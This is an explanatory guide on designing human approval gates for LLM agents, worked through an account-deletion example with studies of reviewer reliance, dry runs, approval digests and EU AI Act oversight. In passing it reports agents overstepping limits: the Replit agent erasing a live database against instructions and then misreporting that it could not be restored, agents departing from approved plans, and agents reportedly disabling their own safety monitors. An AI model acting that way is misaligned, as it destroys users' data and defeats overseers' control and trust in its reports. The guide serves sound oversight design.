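An agent can't discover an unfamiliar table by thinking harder about the plan. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that imagine the results of their actions before choosing one, and found that in a simulated household much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents that could inspect the current state before acting skipped the inspection and committed to impossible or potentially dangerous actions. The paper recommends a validator, an ordinary program that blocks any action whose conditions don't hold. The workflow should also start the dry run automatically, because an agent may skip it if given the choice.

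The content of the dry run's report is just as important. A simple report would show that the command deletes 40,000 accounts, which everybody already knows. A better one would also list every database record that refers to one of those accounts, including 600 entries in the table of prepaid credit, even if nobody had thought of credit beforehand.

This evidence is deterministic, meaning that the same program run on the same data gives the same answer. It can still mislead in several ways:

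- The program may miss a record that identifies the customer by email address instead of account number.
- It can't see anything in another system, such as gift cards that a shop keeps track of separately.
- The data may have changed since someone made the copy.
- The dry run may itself change something. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a database command that starts with "SELECT", the usual word for reading data, may call a function that does more than read.

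The last problem is a reason to run the test on a copy, or through a login that has no power to change data.

Untrusted content that the agent has read can distort the summary it gives the reviewer, so the reviewer should get the counts directly from the program.

### What to ask a specialist

A program can count 600 credit records, but it takes someone in finance to tell whether the company still owes the money. Specialists also know the unwritten rules and can often judge how long a loss would go unnoticed.

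People make mistakes too, particularly outside their own field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Sufi's ratings of agents' tools may be an example, because an AI proposed the ratings for 139 of the 148 tools and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal classed a tool as harmless because the AI had missed an option that named an output file.

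It is therefore better to ask the specialist a specific question before showing them the agent's answer. Someone in finance would probably mention credit if asked "What could a customer lose if we deleted their account?", but might not if asked "The agent rates this as low risk. Do you agree?"

### Two different risks with the same score

Many organisations condense a risk assessment into a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and each box coloured green, amber or red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a well-known 2008 critique by Cox, examines the mathematics of these grids. According to a summary by Talbot, who writes about risk management, a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size and a higher rating to the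 smaller of two risks. A grid can be "worse than useless" when the more likely events are also the less serious ones.

For example, suppose a company scores likelihood as 1 below 1%, 2 from 1% to 10%, and 3 above 10%. It scores loss as 1 below $10,000, 2 from $10,000 to $1 million, and 3 above $1 million. It then multiplies the two scores.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Average loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
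| The website slows down for a day | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | 4, amber |
| The company loses its unpaid invoices | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | 4, amber |
| The company loses its supplier contracts | 0.9% | $900,000 | $8,100 | 2, green |

The first two risks get the same score, although the average loss from the second is about 200 times as large. The third gets half the score of the first, although its average loss is about 20 times as large. The same thing happens with real grids. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a grid based on a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

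People also introduce errors when they fill in a risk grid. A review of risk grids in the oil industry, reported by the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, lists "centering bias" among the known faults. This is the tendency to avoid the extreme categories, which puts even more risks in the middle of the grid.

A grid may be good enough for sorting hundreds of minor requests, but at an approval gate, where someone is making one decision, it discards figures that would take only a line to write down. The reviewer needs the chance and the loss as separate figures. Multiplying them, as in the test for whether a gate is worth its cost, avoids the problem of boxes but gives the same average for a 5% chance of losing $120,000 as for a certain loss of $6,000. A company might accept one of these risks and not the other.

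### Why explanations can make a reviewer less careful

AWS's advice to include the agent's reasoning seems sensible, since a reviewer can hardly judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But several experiments have found that explanations make people more willing to follow an AI without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow advice more often, and the increase did not clearly differ between good and bad advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their decisions still improved by two to four percentage points overall, because they rejected less of the good advice. That improvement is useful in routine work, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose job is to catch the rare bad plan.

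Explanations written to persuade or to tell a story may be worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they increased people's reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

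*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an experiment on nurses' work schedules, is a partial exception. Explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice people accepted, but eye tracking showed that people gave more of their attention to the explanation and less to the schedule they were supposed to judge. A reviewer could similarly read the agent's reasons for a deletion instead of the list of accounts.

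*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or noticed an inconsistency in the explanation. Sources help less if nobody opens them, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

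None of these people were approving an agent's plan, and a mistake usually had little consequence for them. Still, the results suggest putting the evidence first, with the agent's reasoning below it or in a collapsed section. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the facts arranged around their consequence, which is not the same as seeing an argument for going ahead. Each figure should link to the record it came from. If the agent writes that no customer will lose anything and the dry run lists 600 accounts with credit, the reviewer should see both statements side by side. If the agent rewrites its assessment to remove the contradiction, the reviewer loses the clearest warning.

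### Two assessments of the account deletion

The first version is the sort of thing an agent might write if someone simply asked it to assess the risk:

> **Risk: LOW (2 out of 10)**
>
> This operation affects only inactive accounts, so customers should see little impact. A full backup is available, and the deletion will run in stages to limit any problems. The plan has passed a careful review. Confidence: 95%.

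A reviewer can't check most of this. They can't tell who did the careful review, whether anyone has ever restored an account from the backup, or what the 95% is based on. The words "inactive" and "minimal" repeat the assumption somebody should question.

For the second version, the database team's program did the fuller kind of dry run on a copy of the database, and someone in finance answered two questions about the results.

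> **Delete inactive customer accounts: risk assessment for plan version 1**
>
> If the agent carries out version 1, customers with 600 of the 40,000 accounts will certainly lose the record of their prepaid credit. This morning's dry run listed every record that refers to one of the accounts, and it showed $120,000 in credit across the 600, an average of $200 per customer. Finance says the credit never expires, so the company would still owe it. We have also had three other serious errors in our last 60 bulk deletions. The database team expects to need two days to restore the 600 accounts and can do so for 30 days, but **nobody has tested this**. Restoring the whole database would erase newer orders. The technical checks in the plan would all pass. Finance would see the missing credit at the end of the month, but many of these customers might not notice within 30 days. Deleting 400 accounts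 first would limit the loss to about six customers, but only if finance compares the total credit before and after, which version 1 does not require. We suggest leaving out the 600 accounts and adding this comparison. Even then, customers could lose something of value that the company records outside this database. We don't know whether any shop gift cards depend on these accounts, or whether deleting an account sends the customer an email.

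This assessment takes a few minutes to read, and the most important fact is in the first line. Before the dry run, there was only a general estimate of a 5% chance of a serious error. The dry run identified a specific error that is certain to happen if the plan doesn't change. A reviewer who knows nothing about databases can see that the plan needs to change and that somebody should answer two questions before the deletion starts.

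The figures apply only to version 1. When the agent writes version 2, the program needs to repeat the dry run, because the agent might leave out the wrong 600 accounts.

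## Asking for the decision and holding the agent to it

Suppose the reviewer sends version 1 of the deletion plan back because of the prepaid credit. Version 2 leaves out the 600 accounts, and a new dry run finds no credit in the other 39,400. The shop confirms that gift cards don't depend on customer accounts. Deleting an account sends the customer an email, but the database team can switch that off. The trial on a copy goes well, and the team restores 100 accounts from the backup. The agent can delete the first 400 accounts as soon as a person agrees.

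### Turning the plan into an exact question

If the agent asks "Approve deployment?", a reviewer may say yes with 400 accounts in mind, and the agent then deletes all 39,400. The approval also has no end date, so the agent could act on it a month later, after some of those customers have started using their accounts again.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on building approvals into software, treats "Approve deployment" as an inadequate request. An approval should cover one exact effect, never a goal. In the sample request, an agent asks to open a makeup quiz. The request names the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, and the opening and closing times. It also requires that the quiz still be unpublished and that nobody has attempted it.

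Limits need spelling out even when they seem obvious. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond routine instructions, possibly because the agents took them as broader permission than anyone intended (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

An exact request for the deletion might look like this:

> **Delete the first 400 inactive accounts from the live customer database?** If you approve, the agent will permanently delete the 400 accounts in list A, using the command tested on the copy, and then stop. These accounts were chosen at random from the 39,400 in plan version 2, and none holds prepaid credit. Before the agent starts, a program will confirm that last night's backup is complete, that closure emails are off, and that no listed account has gained any credit. The agent may not delete other accounts, email customers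 or run for more than 30 minutes. If a customer on the list has logged in since the dry run, the agent will skip that account and not replace it. Your approval is valid today from 18:00 to 20:00, after which the agent must ask again. Deleting the other 39,000 accounts needs a new decision, after finance has compared the total credit before and after this deletion. If you refuse, the agent will delete nothing, every account will keep working, and the company will pay to store them for longer. List A, plan version 2 and the risk assessment are attached.

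The entry on refusal shows the reviewer that saying no has almost no downside here. The entry would matter more if the agent had stopped halfway through moving accounts from one database to another, because a refusal might then leave customers unable to log in.

As in the risk assessment, a program should fill in the figures. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, a developer's guide (Holloran, 2026), gives the example of a screen that reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". A reviewer would notice that error at once, but could not detect it if the agent said only that it was processing the customer's refund.

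A program can also reject some requests before they take up anyone's time. In the UT Austin lecture, the program checks that the request is complete, that the things it names exist, and that the agent is allowed to ask for this kind of action. A request to delete account 51,200 should go straight back to the agent if that account doesn't exist.

### Answers other than yes and no

A reviewer who can only accept or refuse has to wave through small faults or throw away a plan that is mostly good. Six answers cover most situations:

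| Answer | Example | What the agent must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | "Go ahead." | Do exactly what the request describes, then stop |
| Approve part | "Only the accounts on list A that never placed an order." | Prepare a new request for that part and leave the rest alone |
| Approve with conditions | "Yes, once the support desk knows about it." | Wait until a program or a named person confirms the condition |
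| Send back | "Find out whether any of these customers have open complaints." | Revise the plan without carrying out any of it, then show what changed |
| Reject | "We are keeping these accounts." | Stop, and look for no other way to the same result |
| Pass to someone else | "Ask the head of customer service." | Keep waiting while that person reads the same request |

Partial approval needs the most care because the steps of a plan often depend on each other. Someone who approves the deletion but removes the restore test to save an hour has approved a plan that nobody assessed. The agent should turn any edited request into a new one, and the reviewer should confirm it in its final form. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, similarly advises that for jobs approved by a separate system, a changed request needs a new job, and the answer that restarts the agent should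 not rewrite the old job.

A condition is useful only if someone can tell whether it holds. A program can check that closure emails are off, and the head of the support desk can confirm that the desk knows. Nobody can confirm "as long as customers don't mind", so a reviewer who is worried about customers' reactions should send the plan back.

A reviewer who refuses a request should give a reason. Holloran suggests a short one, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that the agent can correct the mistake instead of trying the same call again. The reason should also make clear whether the reviewer objects to this action or to the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want tools to make. Neither forwarding a request to someone else nor leaving it unanswered counts as approval.

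### Who should answer, and when it takes two people

Under Holloran's rule for authority, people may approve only what they are allowed to do themselves. If a support worker who can't issue a $5,000 refund can approve one that an agent proposes, the worker has gained a power the company withheld. The program should check the approver's permissions again just before the action, because people change jobs while requests wait.

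Authority and knowledge often belong to different people. The manager of the customer database has the authority to delete accounts but knows little about what the company owes, while someone in finance knows what it owes but has no authority to delete anything. The agent can ask each of them a separate question. Finance answers "Does the company owe these customers anything?" and the manager answers "May the agent delete these accounts?" The agent needs both answers, but only the manager's gives permission.

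In the UT Austin lecture, one person's approval is enough for sending an email or publishing grades. Destructive actions such as deleting data need approval from two people, or an emergency procedure with stricter identity checks, more detailed logging and a review afterwards.

A second reviewer adds most when they know different things from the first. Suppose someone from the database team understands 60% of the serious errors in such requests and catches 80% of those, or 48% of the total. A colleague with the same knowledge and success rate would raise the total to about 58%, if the two missed errors independently. A finance specialist who understood none of those errors but half of the remaining 40%, and caught 80% of the ones they understood, would raise it to 64%. Each reviewer should decide before seeing the other's decision.

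The person who asked for the work should not be the only one to approve a destructive action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log in which an email agent asks whoever started the job to approve its draft. That is reasonable for an email, since the sender knows what it should say, but not for the deletion, where any harm would fall on customers.

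### From the answer to the action

After the reviewer says yes, the agent may change the list, a customer may log in, or a network fault may make the program run twice. The following steps, which mostly follow the UT Austin lecture, make sure that the agent does what the person approved:

1. **Save the state.** The program that runs the agent saves the plan, the results so far and the point the agent has reached. The agent can then shut down while it waits.
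2. **Fix the content.** The program computes a digest, which is a short code derived from every character of the request and its attachments. If anyone changes a single account number, the code changes too.
3. **Wait for the decision.** When the reviewer approves, the program stores the digest with the reviewer's identity, the time, an expiry time and a number that it will accept only once. The lecture's sample approval lasts 15 minutes.
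4. **Check again.** Just before acting, the program computes the digest afresh and compares it with the approved one. It confirms that the approval is unexpired and unused, and that the circumstances are still those the reviewer relied on, such as a working backup.
5. **Execute.** The program carries out the request once. If any check has failed, it does nothing and prepares a new request.
6. **Record.** The program stores what happened, including what it found in the database afterwards.

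A matching digest shows only that the request's content has not changed, so the content has to include everything that matters. If the request contains the instruction "delete every account with no login for 24 months" but does not list the accounts, its digest will be the same next week, although the instruction will then delete different accounts. Including a fixed list of accounts in the request avoids this.

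The single-use number prevents a replay, in which one approval triggers the action twice. Holloran names several causes, including a double click, a retry after a delay, and a crash after the action but before the program records it. Deleting the accounts on list A again would do no harm, because they would already be gone. But if the command picked 400 accounts at random on each run, a replay would delete another 400. When a crash leaves it unclear whether the action happened, a person should check the database before anyone issues a new approval.

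A customer could also log in between the last check and the deletion. The database can prevent this by locking each account while the program checks and deletes it.

None of these steps helps if the agent can delete accounts without going through them. The lecture describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but the instruction was only text, and the agent's login let it change the live database. In the account-deletion example, the agent should have a read-only login. A separate program should do the deleting and accept only a list that matches a current approval.

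### How two agent frameworks pause and resume

Developers rarely write their own code for pausing and saving. LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two frameworks for building agents, provide it, as LangChain's documentation and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explain.

A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes, and the developer can place an "interrupt" anywhere in a node. When the program reaches an interrupt, LangGraph saves the current state, sends a request to the reviewer's screen, and waits indefinitely. The program resumes when the reviewer answers. The answer can be a yes, a number or an edited plan, and the developer can define which forms are valid.

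In the Agents SDK, the developer marks which tools need approval. When the agent tries to use one, the run pauses and returns the tool's name and the details of the call. The developer's program can save the run, load it later, record an approval or rejection, and continue. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* adds that a request from an agent working under another agent appears in the main run, so a reviewer doesn't have to look for it elsewhere.

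| | LangGraph | OpenAI's Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Where it pauses | Wherever the developer puts an interrupt | Before a call to a marked tool |
| Answers it accepts | Any data the developer allows | Approve or reject, for one call or for future ones too |
| Where it resumes | At the beginning of the node that paused | Where it left off |
| What can go wrong | The code before the interrupt runs a second time | The saved run may not suit a newer version of the agent |

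LangGraph is easier for a gate between stages because it can stop as soon as the plan exists. With the Agents SDK, a developer has to attach the gate to whatever tool begins the next stage, because writing a plan is not a tool call. For the account deletion, that tool could be "delete batch", which takes the list and its digest.

It is easy to overlook that LangGraph restarts the node when it resumes after a pause. If the node picks 400 accounts at random before pausing, it will pick a different 400 when it resumes, and the agent will have a list that nobody has seen. LangChain advises putting anything with lasting effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. Comparing digests of the two lists would also catch the mistake.

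In the Agents SDK, an ordinary approval applies to one call, but the option "always approve" lets later calls through without asking. A reviewer who chose it for the first 400 accounts would probably also have approved the other 39,000. Developers can also write a rule for when the SDK asks for approval. OpenAI's example requires approval for an email only if the subject contains "refund", so an email headed "Your money back" would go out without approval. When real money is involved, the rule should depend on what the agent is about to do, not on how the agent describes it.

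The facts behind a request can change during a long wait for approval, so LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies before making a change. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the paused run, because the agent's instructions or tools may also change. Neither guide describes an automatic check that the outside world still matches the request, so the team has to write one. Expiry times also differ between products. Cloudflare offers one kind of approval that can wait for months or longer and another that expires at a time the developer sets.

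### Agents often depart from their plans

Digests and restricted logins control the final action, but between gates an agent does a lot of work guided only by the plan, which it may not follow. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The earlier version, which Felder and colleagues cite, covered 16,991.

Four language models took turns running the agent, which had to repair real software faults. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair the code, and validate the repair. In other conditions, Liu and colleagues removed the plan, left out a phase, added one, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps. They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

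compliance = (A × B × C)^(1/3)

A is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and B is the share that it carried out in the right order. C is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any extra kinds of phase the agent added. An agent that found the code, repaired it and stopped would score 0.5 for both A and B and 1 for C. Its compliance would be 0.63.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, particularly for easier faults. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but frequently left phases out or changed their order. Devstral-small often wrote the reproduction test before the repair, even when the plan put the repair first. Both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini tended to write a reproduction test when the plan left it out.

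Liu and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on ways of working learned in training. A plan is only advice to the model, which chooses each action largely from what has just happened. As the run gets longer, error messages and file contents accumulate, and the plan becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models repair more faults, and a team could easily do the same.

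All four models repaired fewer faults without the standard plan, but they tended to do even worse with a plan that was missing a phase. This is partly because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 of 497 runs when the plan omitted the reproduction test. Still, a reviewer who deletes a step to save time may do more damage than expected.

Departing from the plan sometimes improved the result. Depending on the model, the agent repaired between 11 and 34 faults without a plan that it had failed to repair with one. That range fell to between 4 and 16 when Liu and colleagues excluded faults whose results varied between runs. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then waste effort trying to pass it.

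The study is only a rough guide to what happens after an approval. The plans came from the agent's built-in instructions, and no person had approved them. The models were smaller or older than today's best. The score covers only phases, so an agent could score a perfect 1 while editing the wrong file. The way a team writes and enforces a plan may also matter, since agents carried out more of the reviewers' requests with Waypoint than with ordinary plan modes.

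### Which departures need a new approval

Requiring approval for every departure would block the useful ones. A better rule is that the agent must ask again if the difference could change what happens to anyone or anything outside the test copy, or if it removes a protection the reviewer was counting on. The request for the deletion already lets the agent skip accounts but not add or replace any. For other departures, the rule works out like this:

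| What the agent does differently | New approval? |
|---|---|
| Reads another table or runs an extra test on the copy | No, unless it finds something the reviewer should know |
| Deletes the same accounts with a different command | Yes, because the new command may have other effects, such as sending emails |
| Closes the accounts instead of deleting them | Yes, because customers would still lose access and the reviewer has not considered it |
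| Skips the restore test, or leaves it until after the deletion | Yes, before the agent deletes anything |

Skipped checks need special attention because the agents in the study often left out or reordered phases. Comparing the list of accounts would not reveal that the agent never tested the backup. The program that deletes accounts should therefore start only after it receives the restore test result directly from the backup system.

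When a departure needs approval, the agent should stop and give the reviewer something to decide on. The UT Austin lecture recommends a short package with the reason for stopping, the current state, and a proposed new request that the agent has prepared but not carried out. A reviewer can answer "Two accounts on list A have gained credit since this morning. Delete the other 398?" in a few seconds.

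### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of some agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

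- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The article makes the choice of measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it, and does not require an approval gate before every action. A gate can let a person override a plan, but the person also needs a way to stop the agent between gates. If the agent is deleting accounts, a safe halt would mean finishing or cancelling the deletion in progress and listing the accounts already deleted.

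If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The requirements don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

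Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have duties from the same dates. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they must keep logs for at least six months. An agent that deletes inactive shop accounts is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the same standards are sensible for it.

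### What record an approval should leave

Months after the deletion, a customer may ask why their account is gone. The company should be able to find out who approved the deletion, what the approver saw, and whether the agent did what was approved. Agent frameworks may not store all of this. Holloran notes that OpenAI's SDK records the decision, but the team has to keep its own record of who approved what and when.

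A record for the first 400 accounts could contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The exact text, list A, plan version 2, the risk assessment and the digest |
| Decision | Finance's answer and the database manager's approval, with names, times and any conditions |
| Checks before starting | At 18:04, the digest matched, the backup was complete, closure emails were off, and two customers had logged in |
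| Action | The command, the login it used, and when it started and finished |
| Result | 398 accounts gone and no others changed, according to a count in the database |
| Reversal | Who can restore the accounts, and the date the backup expires |

The result should come from the database, not the agent. After erasing SaaStr's data, the agent told its user that nobody could restore the data, but the user then restored it.

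Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping at least four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and requests for help, and its exchanges with people. Their sample log also shows why the request for approval needs its own record. A language model, rather than a fixed rule, judged whether it was time to ask for approval, and the log includes its reasoning. If such a model wrongly decides that no approval is due, the log may be the only way to find out why nobody was asked.

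The team should also keep refusals and returned requests, with the reasons, and store the whole record where the agent can't change it. The record should not keep customer details the company meant to erase. Account numbers are enough to answer most complaints, but the digest alone is not, because nobody can recover the list from it.

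## Checking whether reviewers catch flawed plans

Digests and restricted logins can hold an agent to an approved plan, but they don't help if the reviewer has approved a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an older experiment, comes closest to testing plan reviewers. It gave 248 people six everyday tasks to do with an agent, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation.

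The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent started, and the others had to accept them as written. In each group, about half supervised the execution by approving or correcting every action, while the agent worked alone for the other participants.

Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. After the planning stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if someone said yes to a plan with the top quality rating or no to any other plan.

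| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, lowest to highest of the four groups | Correct results when the agent worked alone on the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 75–85% | 6% |

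The figures for the sound plans are high because people trusted nearly everything, not because they judged well. In the two groups that couldn't edit, participants distrusted both flawed and sound plans about 13% of the time, so their distrust didn't help identify the flawed ones.

The scoring was harsh in places. The credit card plan left out a step for finding the full card number, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan were mostly right. The trip plan, by contrast, was sound, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out.

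The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, as participants had learned in training. So the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, only 11% in one group and 20% in the other distrusted it.

### What editing and supervision achieved

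Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 out of 5 to about 2.4, and the agent then completed the task in 10% to 13% of cases instead of none. But the sound plans had started with a perfect 5, so editing could only lower their rating, and it fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the agent's success rate dropped from around 92% to around 78%. Across all six tasks, editing reduced average plan quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

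Supervising the execution clearly helped on only one task, the trip. With a person approving each action, success rose from about 5% to only about 22%, because some people noticed that the agent had picked the wrong itinerary. On the currency task, people who supervised an unedited plan never got a correct result. They could correct an action but could not add the missing one.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made far more planning mistakes than newer models do. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a different team, He and colleagues, had several models write 200 plans each for another set of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty ones. In addition, the participants in the 2025 experiment were crowd workers, who earned a bonus of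 five pence for each good plan and each correct result and lost nothing if the agent mishandled money.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that one reason for the misplaced trust was that the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant left most of them alone because "they looked fine". This explanation probably still applies, since newer models write plans that look at least as good.

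### Approving plans or supervising actions

Based on this experiment, Del Rosario and colleagues advise that in many critical systems, the agent should plan by itself and people should supervise the execution. For the highest-risk work, they also recommend requiring an expert to approve the whole plan before execution begins.

Little evidence supports the general advice. Supervision produced a clear benefit on one task out of six, and professional testers at permission prompts have since let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. The experiment also didn't test the kind of approval used between stages, because participants could rewrite a plan but could not refuse it or send the agent back to investigate. They didn't have to be experts in the task either. The results are a reason not to have laypeople rewrite plans that may already be sound, but they don't justify leaving people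 out of planning.

People may also leave an agent unsupervised. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning during a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Correcting an agent during a run was also hard. One developer said the agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

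The currency task provides the best argument for approving plans before high-risk work. Every action the agent took was correct, but the plan left out a necessary one. Someone who sees only one action at a time can hardly notice that. The account deletion had the same kind of fault, a missing check for prepaid credit.

It is uncertain whether an expert would notice the omission, because the experiment had no experts and the developers in the interviews often deferred to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. When work can't be undone, it still makes sense to have a specialist approve the plan, in addition to the separate decision before the irreversible action. The specialist should write objections and let the agent make the changes, which avoids some of the damage that editing did to sound plans. The team should then measure how well this works instead of assuming that expertise is enough.

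### When people stop checking

A mistake that gets past the plan review may not get a second look. Five of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged finished work by its plan. One of them said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had built a series of documents so that the agent could "blindly follow" the resulting task list.

These developers had a practical reason, since reading a plan takes much less effort than reading thousands of lines of code, and they had often put a lot of work into the plan themselves. But agents depart from their plans, so a plan can't be evidence of what happened. Anyone checking the result of the account deletion should look at the database before the plan.

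Some developers accepted code because it passed its tests, and one trusted an answer more when two agents gave similar answers. Neither shortcut helps reviewers catch a mistake in the original request.

Checking can also decline within a single session. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* reports a user study in which 13 people at an industrial research laboratory repaired plans for answering eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book. The participants worked for 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, they often recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results. In the second half, many hurried to finish and accepted answers that looked plausible.

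Trust scores were also higher after the session than before it, at 5.54 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale, but the two scores came from different questions. Before the session, people rated how far they trusted information from language models in general. Afterwards, they rated their trust in two specific functions, which merged or split steps of a plan. The higher score may only mean that people trusted those functions more than language models in general. The decline in checking is also uncertain because the researchers observed it without counting checks, though it fits the falling catch rates at permission prompts.

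Participants had described themselves as careful, averaging 5.31 out of 7 on whether they usually verified what a language model told them. A team therefore can't learn how well its reviewers check plans by asking them.

### A procedure for reviewing a plan

The following procedure gives the reviewer something to check besides whether the plan reads well. The examples come from version 1 of the deletion plan, which would have erased customers' credit.

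1. Before opening the plan, the reviewer writes down the goal and the worst outcome. Someone in finance might write "Stop storing data about people who have left" and "Delete a customer we owe money to".
2. The reviewer checks the main premises against a source that doesn't depend on the agent. The plan assumes that people who don't log in are no longer customers. A billing report could contradict this, but a summary by the same agent would probably repeat it.
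3. The reviewer looks for what is missing by listing what else an account might hold or affect, such as orders, credit, complaints and subscriptions, and finding where the plan deals with each.
4. The reviewer traces one item through the entire plan. For a customer who bought credit three years ago and hasn't logged in since, this means finding out whether the account is on the list, what happens to the credit, and whether a restore would bring it back.
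5. The reviewer compares the plan with the goal and the worst outcome, and decides. If an important premise is still unchecked, the plan goes back.

The choice of item in the fourth step matters a great deal. Only 600 of the 40,000 accounts hold credit, so an account picked at random would reveal the problem 1.5% of the time, and a reviewer would have to trace about 200 to have a 95% chance of finding one. It is far quicker to start from the worst outcome and look for an account it could happen to.

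The first step has the most experimental support, though it is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on wrong advice from an AI when they have to make their own decision before seeing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions this kind of intervention, known as cognitive forcing, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and they failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

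A plan reviewer also commits to less than the people in those experiments, who gave a complete answer to the problem. The reviewer writes down only a goal and a danger. A specialist could come closer to a complete answer by listing the checks they would want before a deletion and only then reading the agent's list.

Effort matters in the second step. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. A reviewer is more likely to consult the billing report if it is one click away than if they have to request it from another department.

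The third and fourth steps have a good rationale, but only a test could show that they work. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automated system didn't point out. The prepaid credit is a problem of the second kind, and rereading the plan's own steps won't reveal it. Tracing an item could have exposed the fault in the currency plan, because someone following the 5,000 dollars would have found no separate action to sell them. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the agent's predicted action beside each step of the plan, which would make this tracing easier.

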